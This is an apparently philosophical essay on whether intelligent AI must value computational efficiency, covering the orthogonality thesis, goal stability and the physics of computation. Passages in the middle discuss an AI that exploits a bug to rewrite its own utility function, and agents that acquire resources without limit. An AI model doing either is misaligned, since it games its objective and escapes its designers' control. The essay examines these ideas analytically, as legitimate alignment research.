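# Must an AI Value Speed and Efficiency? The Orthogonality Thesis and the Limits on AI Goals

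## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. The thesis is harder to apply to computational speed and efficiency. A machine might be very clever without kindness or curiosity, but every real machine has limited time, memory and electricity, and it is hard to see how one that wasted them could be clever at all.

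*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the orthogonality thesis with, among other examples, an AI whose only basic goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. Such a system cares about mathematics, its makers and its own survival only where they affect how many digits it produces. The question is whether it must also care about calculating them quickly and efficiently.

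People who calculate pi care about speed and efficiency. In 2025 StorageReview, a publication that tests data-storage hardware, computed 314 trillion digits on a single server in 110 days, using 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The previous record, 300 trillion digits, had taken a cluster of machines about 225 days and an estimated 33,600 kilowatt-hours, or roughly eight times as much energy per digit. (Guinness World Records confirmed the newer figure in *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).) The engineers were proud of their low energy use, and they ran the working disks without protection against data loss to save power and improve performance. The program that did the arithmetic, y-cruncher, cared about neither speed nor efficiency. It carried out its instructions, and would have done the same on a wasteful machine.

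### Agents and their goals

Unlike y-cruncher, Bostrom's pi calculator is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers have usually taken this to mean acting intentionally and for reasons, which they explain by the agent's beliefs and desires. Some also allow for simpler kinds of agency without mental representations. Philosophers also disagree about when it is right to credit something with a goal. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right whenever doing so helps to predict what the thing will do. Realists also require the thing to have the right internal states.

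Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a rough behavioural test in *General Purpose Intelligence*. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. A program that computes digits of pi does badly on this test. If its disks fail, it stops and waits for an engineer, whereas an agent that wanted digits would look for other disks. The question about efficiency requires only that an agent choose its actions by the results it expects. For such a system, "wanting" something means no more than this and implies no feeling.

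A final goal, often called a "terminal goal" or "terminal value", is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes a person who wants chocolate from the supermarket and so pockets the car keys, but takes them back out when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone whose sole goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who wants cocoa powder only to the extent that it helps with the cake.

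Decision theorists make this precise with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three rising numbers will record that order. To record how strong the preferences are, one can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and find the chance of Cardiff at which the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. Suppose it is 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok is worth

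1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The units are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. A sum like this, which weights each outcome's utility by its probability, is called an expected utility. In the standard theory, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky used the same framework to show how instrumental goals get their value. In his example, a person's sister has pneumonia, and the person assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. Her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities, so the right choice is to give her the drug. Penicillin is not in the utility function, so its value comes entirely from beliefs about what it does. If the person came to believe that the drug would cut her chance of surviving to 0.1, withholding it would have the higher expected utility under the same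 utility function.

Speed can enter the pi calculator's reasoning in just this way. Say that its utility is the number of digits it has calculated by the time its hardware wears out. A slow, reliable program would give it 1,000 digits for certain. A fast one would give 2,000 with probability 0.9 and, because of a possible bug, none with probability 0.1, for an expected 1,800. The AI runs the fast program. If the fast program worked only four times in ten, the expectation would fall to 800 and the AI would run the slow one. Its utility function counts digits throughout and has no term for speed. (Programmers might write such a function into a machine, or an observer might use one merely to summarise the machine's preferences. Armstrong separates the two, since many possible designs contain no explicit utility function.)

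Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

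### Four senses of "valuing efficiency"

With these terms in place, "the AI values efficiency" can mean any of four things:

1. The system is efficient. It gets a lot of result from each unit of time, energy or memory.
2. Its makers reward efficiency. In designing or training it, they favour versions that use less.
3. It wants efficiency as a means. It economises because the savings help it towards something else.
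4. It wants efficiency as an end. It would take the cheaper of two routes even if the savings were good for nothing.

No item on this list implies the next, though it is easy to assume that it does. For example, a woman who rents a flat for its garden and then finds a job at the end of the street has a very efficient journey to work, but nobody rewarded her for shortening it. Similarly, a chess program copied onto a newer laptop gets faster without being rewarded for speed.

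Rewarding efficiency need not produce a desire for it. Poultry breeders favour hens that lay more eggs per kilogram of feed, so their hens become more efficient over the generations. But the hens want grain, and have no notion of the ratio the breeders used to select their ancestors.

*Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference between means and ends by contrasting someone who learns carpentry because they need a table with a neighbour who enjoys the work itself. The person who needs the table may well learn to saw quickly and waste little wood, but if someone gave them a table, they would no longer have a reason to saw. Bostrom makes the related point that filing a tax return serves many human purposes, yet one would not normally say that people have a drive to do it.

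The reverse inference also fails, because valuing something doesn't make a person good at it. Someone can love thrift for its own sake and still be bad at it, for example by driving across town to save a few pence on petrol and spending more than that on the trip.

Wanting efficiency as a means and wanting it as an end usually produce the same behaviour, so to tell them apart we have to consider a case where efficiency serves no other purpose. Suppose the pi calculator has two ways of getting the same digits, one using one kilowatt-hour and the other using two, and the saved electricity has no other use. It will be indifferent between them if it wants efficiency only as a means, but if it wants efficiency as an end, it will choose the method that uses less electricity, because its utility function assigns more utility to the outcome with less waste.

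Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this form, with a key in place of efficiency. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Another layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid with no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

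The model did not necessarily want keys for their own sake. Yudkowsky describes instrumental values as shortcuts in planning. Treating "get the key" as good in general saves effort, but the shortcut fails where keys no longer open doors. A model that doesn't detect this failure looks somewhat like one that values keys in themselves. Arghal and colleagues caution that limited ability can distort behavioural measures of this kind, and that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. An AI that kept saving electricity after the savings had become worthless would be similarly hard to interpret, because it might value economy or might only be following a habit.

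### The argument that an AI must value efficiency

The case for thinking that efficiency is a value no intelligent machine can lack goes roughly like this:

- Premise 1: An AI's resources are finite.
- Premise 2: Intelligence under finite resources requires using them well.
- Premise 3: Whatever an agent's intelligence requires, the agent must value.
- Conclusion: Every intelligent AI values efficiency.

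Any machine that anyone could build has finite resources. Theorists discuss an ideal agent, AIXI, that has no such limits, but as Armstrong notes, it is incomputable. Premise 2 is also plausible, since a planner that needs a century to choose its first move is a poor planner, and on some definitions efficiency is part of intelligence. If both are true, an intelligent AI will *be* efficient, at least up to a point. But the conclusion is about what the AI values, so the argument depends almost entirely on Premise 3, which links being efficient to valuing efficiency.

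Premise 3 is too strong if taken without restriction. Human thought requires sodium ions to cross the membranes of nerve cells, but people were thinking for thousands of years before anyone had heard of sodium. It seems, then, that an agent can meet a requirement without valuing it or even knowing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a subtler case. A dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, because otherwise the tooth won't come out, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it.

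A defender of the argument would do better to claim that efficiency resembles the dentist's instruments rather than the pain or the sodium. This claim has some merit, although the sodium comparison looks right where an AI is efficient because engineers gave it fast chips and good algorithms. But an agent that has to decide for itself when to stop deliberating, or which of two methods to run, seems obliged to consider how much time and computation it uses, and that looks a good deal like caring about efficiency. The step from considering efficiency to caring about it is even easier on Dennett's view of goals, which counts efficiency as one of a system's aims if treating it as one predicts the system's choices well.

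Even then, the dentist wants her forceps only as a means to the extraction. Premise 3 does not specify whether the agent must value efficiency as a means or as an end, and the second, stronger reading is harder to defend. Yudkowsky discusses a parallel mistake, the idea that a creature whose only goal was to spread its genes would starve unless it also had a final goal of eating. He points out that people don't need a final goal of opening car doors to get into their cars, and they don't spend all day opening them. On the face of it, a pi calculator could likewise value speed only as a means. The remaining question is whether efficiency is an exception, so that an agent must value it as more than a means to be intelligent at all.

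Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a very intelligent system will do: from the competence of designers who set out to give it a particular goal, from a human mind on which it is modelled, or from instrumental reasons that hold for a wide range of final goals. The third already leads him to expect that a software agent might want more efficient algorithms as a means to its goals. If every AI also had to value efficiency as a final goal, we could predict that much about a system without knowing who built it or why. Such a value would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals and is compatible with a merely instrumental interest in speed. It would also affect behaviour. An AI that valued efficiency for its own sake might stop calculating pi once the next digit took too much time or energy. If it valued efficiency only as a means to calculating pi, it would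 use all the energy it saved to calculate more digits, and Bostrom argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire resources without limit.

Human intuition is a poor guide here, because evolution made humans care about effort. Bostrom writes that it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to energy expenditure, food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved. But he adds that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

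## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Whether efficiency is an exception to the orthogonality thesis depends on what the thesis claims. Bostrom first describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, each point is a possible agent, and an agent whose goal is to calculate pi could be dim or brilliant. Bostrom then qualifies the claim, saying only that such agents are possible "in principle", and that this holds for "more or less" every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal.

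The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so would not stay intelligent for long, but not for a final goal that every intelligent agent must share. If efficiency were such a goal, almost every example people use to illustrate the thesis, from the pi calculator to a machine that wants only paperclips, would be a counterexample to it.

"In principle" restricts the claim to what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might find it hard to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human wishes. He also expects some goals to be easier to instil than others. He thinks, for example, that it would be easier to make an AI that counts the grains of sand on an island than one with human-like values. So the thesis could be true even if the AIs that people actually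 build tend strongly towards certain goals.

### A weak form and a strong form

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation is enough to find good ways of pursuing it. Making paperclips is tractable, but making the number of apples on a table both odd and even is not, because the goal contradicts itself. A goal can also be consistent but intractable. Yudkowsky's example is making the hash of the universe's entire physical state come out as zero as often as possible, where a hash is a fixed-length number produced by scrambling data. Nobody could work out how to do that, however much they were paid.

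The strong form adds that the agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". On this view, a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out which actions achieve it.

This makes the strong form a claim about efficiency. Suppose a firm that is paid to make paperclips could plan a better factory using a million hours of processor time. If the strong form is right, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could find an equally good plan in about the same time. If every such machine needed ten million hours, because it spent nine million keeping itself from thinking about how pointless paperclips are, the weak form would still be true but the strong form would be false. The strong form would also be false if wanting efficiency as an end were the only way to use computation well. A machine that wanted only digits of pi might still be possible, but it would waste computation,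 and a mathematician paid by the digit could compute more digits on the same hardware.

Researchers disagree about how much waste would refute the strong form. In a discussion on Arbital, the website that first hosted the article, Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach about 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who doubts the strong form, wanted the ratio to approach 100% as systems became more sophisticated.

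Yudkowsky also avoids making the strong form true by definition. He counts only the work of finding actions that achieve a goal in the outside world as part of that goal's difficulty. If paperclip maximisers had trouble continuing to want paperclips, or designing successors that wanted them, and kinder machines had no such trouble, he would treat this as evidence against the thesis rather than as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

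(The terms "weak" and "strong" have another use. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the strong thesis is that intelligence and goals can combine freely in any given environment, and the weak one is that for each combination there is some environment that allows it. The paper's counterexamples depend on what surrounds the AI, and so count only against the strong thesis in that sense.)

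### The number of possible minds

Bostrom first argues that human minds are a poor sample of possible minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. Yudkowsky calculates that if a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. The claim that no mind has a given property therefore has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false.

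One problem with the argument from numbers is that it works for any property. The same reasoning would show that there are minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, an example considered in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the fuller text of Yudkowsky's article. Such minds may well exist, but one would expect them to be weak, hampered by other defects, or complicated to specify. A sceptic can think the same about minds that want paperclips. The article accepts that the argument would persuade such a sceptic only of an "ultraweak" form of the thesis.

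The mathematician Anton Geraschenko offers a better analogy in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016). There are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorisations, because a theorem covers them all. Likewise, having 2^1,000,000 chances to find an exception is weak evidence that one exists if a single constraint applies to every mind. People who think that limited computing power forces an agent to value efficiency are proposing such a constraint, which would apply to every bounded mind. The size of the space is useful mainly as an argument against people who picture AI as one kind of creature and ask what it will want.

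### Hume on reason and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A forecast of rain makes people take umbrellas only if they would rather stay dry. Bostrom uses Hume's view to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would form certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it the matching desires. If Hume was right, the beliefs could not produce those desires by themselves.

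Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could survive without it:

- Beliefs can motivate, but an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them.
- Some beliefs motivate on their own, but an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them.
- Engineers could build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to a belief or a desire, and could still make it pursue any goal they chose.

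Bostrom argues similarly that even if moral facts motivate whoever fully understands them, an excellent planner might lack the faculty for understanding them. He doesn't show that any of these possibilities is real, but the weak form of the thesis needs only one of them. They give less support to the strong form, because a machine that had to override its own beliefs about the good at every decision sounds like the twisted and inefficient agent that Yudkowsky thinks nobody would have to build.

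Hume also complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what *is* to what *ought* to be, without explaining where the "ought" came from. Yudkowsky needs only part of this, that some questions are purely factual and one can answer them without deciding what is good. People can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether they should go outside. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?" are also factual questions. A machine that acted on the answers would need no opinion about what it ought to do. Its calculations would never involve the value of human life, so it could take people apart for their atoms without disagreeing with them about that value.

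The arithmetic test also reveals a weakness in one possible version of the argument, that every preference has some cause in the mind and a different cause would produce a different preference. The same is true of the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, so this version shows no more than the argument from numbers did. The version about factual questions is stronger, because a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would order the wrong number of parts for its factory, whereas a preference for paperclips need not distort any prediction about how steel bends.

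The argument still has a gap concerning efficiency. A machine with limited computing power cannot investigate every factual question, so it needs some ranking of better and worse to choose which ones to pursue. The Arbital article concedes this and turns to instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser can rank questions by how many paperclips the answers are likely to yield. It can study electromagnetism without being curious, as long as it can see as well as we can that the knowledge will be useful later. If critics can tell that a more curious machine would make more paperclips, then a competent paperclip maximiser can tell too, and will do the same research. The same reasoning applies to a taste for efficiency, provided that the machine can judge which computations are worthwhile without using more computing power on the judging than it saves.

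### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's most direct argument for the strong form begins with aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in responding. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for better plans, and remember to grow food and do research in the meantime. This thinking is therefore possible with reasonable effort. A machine that wanted the paperclips themselves, rather than the pay, would face the same problems and could use the same solutions.

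The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the argument using the example of making tiny titanium cubes. It argues that for every mind that could calculate how to make the cubes efficiently if paid enough, another possible mind has those calculations "hooked right into the action system". A person who had to sell cubes to feed their family would not stop because cubes are boring, and neither would a machine whose actions followed directly from its calculations about cubes, even though it might understand ethics well enough to answer every question on a written exam correctly.

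This argument is stronger than the previous two because it starts with an ability that people plainly have. It also seems to fit the pi calculator. A mathematician paid by the digit would look for fast algorithms even if they had no love of speed, so a machine whose goal was to produce digits could presumably do the same. But the example doesn't quite isolate the effect of the pay. People also get tired and bored, and dislike wasted effort for its own sake, so some of their efficiency may come from those traits and not from the money. Settling the matter would take an example of a paid worker who was indifferent to effort and still worked efficiently.

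### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky argues that an agent with an odd goal would not choose to change it. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he opposes murder now and would expect the pill to lead to murders. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a benefactor of humanity, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and its reformed self would make fewer paperclips.

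Theorists have proved versions of this. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an early proof that a certain kind of agent will not choose to change its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then showed which agents the result applies to. In their main example, an AI playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that would let it change its own utility function, so that every outcome counted as a perfect score. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

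- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It uses the bug, since everything will then seem perfect.
- An "ignorant" agent does not take into account that the change would affect its later moves. It is indifferent, and may use the bug by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect on its later moves and judges them by its present utility function. It leaves the bug alone, because its altered self would play worse chess.

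Gandhi is a realistic agent in this sense. He refuses the pill because of how he evaluates the future, and an equally clever agent of another design might take it. But the proof for realistic agents holds for any utility function within the model, so the goal of making paperclips is as stable as the goal of being kind. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent can make changes that speed up its computation but leave its behaviour essentially the same. An agent built to calculate pi could therefore make itself faster without acquiring a new final goal.

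One objection is that the argument proves too much, since it also seems to imply that every belief is as stable as every goal. Someone who believes that the sky is green might refuse a pill that would make them think it blue, because they would then believe something false. Yudkowsky answers that a sensible agent plans to look at the sky and change its mind if it sees blue. It has no similar reason to let observations decide whether it wants paperclips, because it would not expect that to lead to more paperclips.

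The more serious limitation is that Everitt and colleagues assume perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents that sometimes settle for a slightly worse action than the best one. They take an agent that can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step, that values utility one step later at a fraction γ of its value now, and that tolerates a shortfall of up to ε in any choice. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t, compared with an agent that cannot modify itself, is the smaller of

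ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent's discounted future utility can never exceed 10 units. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.9 at step 51, and the full 10 from step 67. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Harm fifty steps away counts for only about half a per cent of its size, so a rewrite with disastrous effects later can look like a negligible mistake now. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, or a slightly wrong utility function, do not get steadily worse in this way.

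These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decay like this. Their formula also has no term for the agent's goal, so it gives no reason to think that a goal of making paperclips is less stable than a goal of promoting human welfare. But their result does mean we cannot infer that a real machine with limited computing power will keep its goal just because a perfect Gandhi would.

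### Agents with unlimited computing power

One can also show that an agent is possible by writing down its design. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited resources, is a formula for choosing actions that maximise whatever reward one supplies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended it from rewards to any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and proved that an optimal way of acting always exists. "Continuous" here means, roughly, that events matter less the later they come, so a long enough stretch of history nearly determines the total utility.

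Without that condition there may be no best way to act. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always earns more (0.5 at step 2, 0.99 at step 100), but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Even without a perfect policy, the agent can still pursue the goal and do well, for example by acting at step 100.

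The theorem covers a pi calculator only if the machine has something like a deadline, or a rule that digits count for less the later it produces them. Either would give it some reason to hurry, but hurrying is not the same as valuing efficiency, since a machine in a hurry might use as much electricity as it could get.

Designs like these refute the claim that all possible minds must want some particular thing, but they cover fewer goals than they may seem to. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI with limits on time and program length, can pursue only functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to give the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. He argues that this is compatible with the thesis, which requires only that some design suit each goal, not that every design suit every goal.

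We can also learn very little from them about efficiency. An agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide what to think about, so the supposed need to value efficiency never arises. Christiano makes a similar point briefly in his reply, observing that we can't infer from unbounded agents how efficient a real one could be.

Yudkowsky answers that researchers can work downwards from the ideal case. They have tried to specify tiling agents, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as trying to make sure that they can trust their future selves to help with their present goals. In early 2017 the best of these designs still needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, for example, one of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and the number of steps for one of size 10 would have more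 than 300 digits. But the designs allowed a free choice of utility function, and Yudkowsky argues that a critic must explain why they could be sped up for some goals and not for others.

That is a fair challenge to people who think every AI will come to value human life. It is less of a challenge to people who think every AI will come to value efficiency, because they can reply that whatever makes a design practical also makes the AI value efficiency. The idealised agents are not evidence against this reply, because they lack whatever makes a design practical.

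### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tried to extend the thesis from ideal agents to ones that people could build. In an earlier draft of his paper, he wrote that he was arguing against the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He began by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to use. In the draft, he claimed that we could build human-level AIs with any remaining goal, if we could build them at all. In the published version, he claimed this only for "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

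Armstrong's argument has three steps, and the first concerns agents that could exist in theory. He imagines an AIXI-like super-agent that has some goal G and sets out to design a practical AI to achieve it. The super-agent would find the most effective design that our world allows, and the result would be a practical agent that pursues G. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must also claim that a human society would fail to design it, even with a million years and enormous resources.

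This makes denying the thesis look far-fetched, but the argument has a gap that matters for efficiency. The most effective machine for achieving G might not have G as its only final goal. If valuing efficiency for its own sake helped a small machine calculate more digits of pi, a super-agent that wanted those digits would build the machine to value it. Evolution produced something similar in humans, who have many final goals other than spreading their genes. By Armstrong's rough test, the small machine might still count as having the goal of calculating pi, because it would reliably produce digits from many starting points. But it would also value efficiency, and the thought experiment does not rule this out.

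The second step is about AIs of roughly human ability. If engineers could build one with an explicit utility function, they could swap in another. For other designs, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, from religious saints to serial killers to instinctive accountants, and suggests that we could give an AI any goal that some human has had. He then extends this range with several tricks. People will pursue almost any instrumental goal if someone holds a gun to their head, so a program could contain both a threatened worker and a simple "gun wielder" that checks whether the worker is achieving G. Programmers could also add random errors and then restore the lost intelligence, or combine two agents into one that pursues a compromise. These tricks support the weak form better than the strong one, because the strong form requires that some agent can do without extra machinery such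 as the gun wielder.

In the third step, about superhuman AIs, Armstrong separates two ways of denying the thesis. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. Against convergence, he argues that designers with other goals would foresee this and do all they could to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If engineers connected it to a human-level AI that picked whichever action best served a goal G, the combination would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible seems committed to the view that no one could build an oracle.

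Armstrong concedes that his arguments work less well against incompleteness, and that they do not prove the thesis for agents we could build. They are also less effective against a universal desire for efficiency, which need not replace an AI's other goals. Designers of an AI meant to calculate pi would try hard to stop it from pursuing philanthropy instead. They might not mind, or even notice, if it also came to value efficiency for its own sake, as long as it kept calculating pi.

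### Possible and probable

Geraschenko accuses defenders of the thesis of switching between two claims without noticing. If "goals" means whatever goals a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true but useless, because it means only that powerful agents can have the goals they can have. If "goals" means every goal we can't currently rule out, the thesis would be useful but is probably false, since we are likely to discover more restrictions. His example is an agent with circular preferences, which might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. The number of possible minds seems to support the existence of powerful agents like this, but defenders of the thesis exclude them.

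Yudkowsky replied that the argument from numbers is only an initial reason to doubt that AIs must want something in particular, and that the later arguments, beginning with Gandhi's pill, do not support circular preferences. He added that nothing he wants to infer from the thesis depends on circular preferences, since both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should still be possible if we consider only agents with consistent preferences. Geraschenko answered that an agent trying to preserve its preferences may be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

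I think Yudkowsky has the better of this on whether the thesis is empty.

Some people hold that every AI will end up caring only about survival, or about all sentient life. These are substantive views, and the orthogonality thesis contradicts them. But Geraschenko is right that there could be undiscovered theorems that restrict the goals of capable agents, and limits on computing power would be a natural place to look for one.

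A related complaint is that defenders of the thesis present a possibility as if it were a probability. They argue that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, and readers conclude that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, so that an AI's goals are like a random draw from all imaginable goals and almost certain to be inhuman. The name encourages this reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". But the conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be possible and still very unlikely. For example, a bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, but the odds against it are about 635 billion to one.

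More careful statements of the thesis avoid the mistake. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis is only that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that any given method of making AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, but treats this as a separate subject. Some critics also accept the distinction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, and disputes only whether its goal would survive training, competition and self-modification. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is tied to what an organism needs to survive and flourish. This is evidence about the minds that evolution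 produces, and tells us less about the minds that other processes could produce.

The same distinction applies to efficiency. Engineers might train every AI they ever build to value efficiency for its own sake, and it would still be false that an AI *must* value it. One workable design for an AI that calculates pi efficiently, but whose only goal is to produce digits, would be enough to show this. That design would not show whether the next AI will value efficiency for its own sake, because that depends on how its developers train it.

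## What computational speed and efficiency are, and whether intelligence includes them

The argument that every AI must value efficiency assumes that intelligence under finite resources requires using those resources well. But a machine has several kinds of resource, and using one of them well often means using another badly. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, describes efficiency as how well something uses resources such as time, memory and energy for its purpose. To turn this into a number, one divides the result by the amount of one particular resource. For a machine that calculates pi, the possible ratios include:

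- digits per second
- digits per joule of energy
- digits per operation, which depends on the algorithm more than on the hardware
- digits per unit of memory

For a machine that learns, one can also ask how much skill it gains per training example.

In computing, speed can mean latency, the wait for a single result, or throughput, the number of results per unit of time. A container ship carries more parcels per day than a courier's van, but each parcel takes weeks to arrive. Adding servers usually raises throughput, but it doesn't reduce latency if each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before.

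Time and memory also trade off against each other. A machine that stored all 314 trillion known digits of pi could look up any of them almost instantly, but would need about 130 terabytes of storage. A machine with very little memory could recalculate digits on request, but much more slowly. Yampolskiy gives an extreme example from communication, in which two people with synchronised clocks send a message of any length using only two pulses, and the delay between the pulses encodes the message. If they measure the delay in microseconds, however, a 40-bit message (about five letters) could take nearly 13 days.

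### Voltage, time and energy

An idealised chip illustrates the conflict between speed and energy efficiency. Each operation charges a tiny capacitor to the supply voltage V and then discharges it, which turns energy proportional to V² into heat. Lowering the voltage therefore saves energy, but it also makes the transistors switch more slowly, so engineers have to reduce the clock rate roughly in proportion. If they halve both the voltage and the clock rate, the job takes twice as long and uses a quarter of the energy.

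Suppose the chip draws 80 watts at full voltage and finishes a job in 100 seconds. The options then look like this:

| Set-up | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip at full voltage | 100 seconds | 8,000 joules |
| One chip at half voltage | 200 seconds | 2,000 joules |
| Two chips at half voltage, sharing the job | 100 seconds | 2,000 joules |

The pair of slow chips seems to do well on both time and energy, but it needs twice as much hardware and works only if the job splits cleanly in two. No set-up in the table is best on time, energy and hardware together.

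Slowing a chip down saves energy only up to a point, because real chips leak current even when idle, and a slower job gives them longer to leak. If the leak were a constant 5 watts, the job on one chip would use 8,500 joules at full voltage, 3,000 at half, 2,500 at a quarter and 4,125 at an eighth, so slowing from a quarter to an eighth would increase the energy used.

### The cost of erasing a bit

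Physics also limits how little energy some operations can use. To erase a bit is to reset it to zero whatever its value was. Two possible states become one, so the memory loses entropy, a measure of disorder. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If the machine releases the entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T, each erased bit costs at least

kT ln 2 joules,

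where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This is Landauer's bound. At 300 K, or roughly room temperature, it comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K it is a hundredth of that.

Today's computers are far from this limit. At the limit, the electricity StorageReview used for its pi record would have been enough to erase about 5 × 10^30 bits at room temperature, or about 17 quadrillion per digit.

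Refrigerating a computer would not get around the bound, because cooling takes work too, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). At 3 K, each erasure would take a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but a refrigerator would have to pump the heat out into a room at 300 K, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved. The method that uses the least energy is to release the heat into the coldest natural surroundings available.

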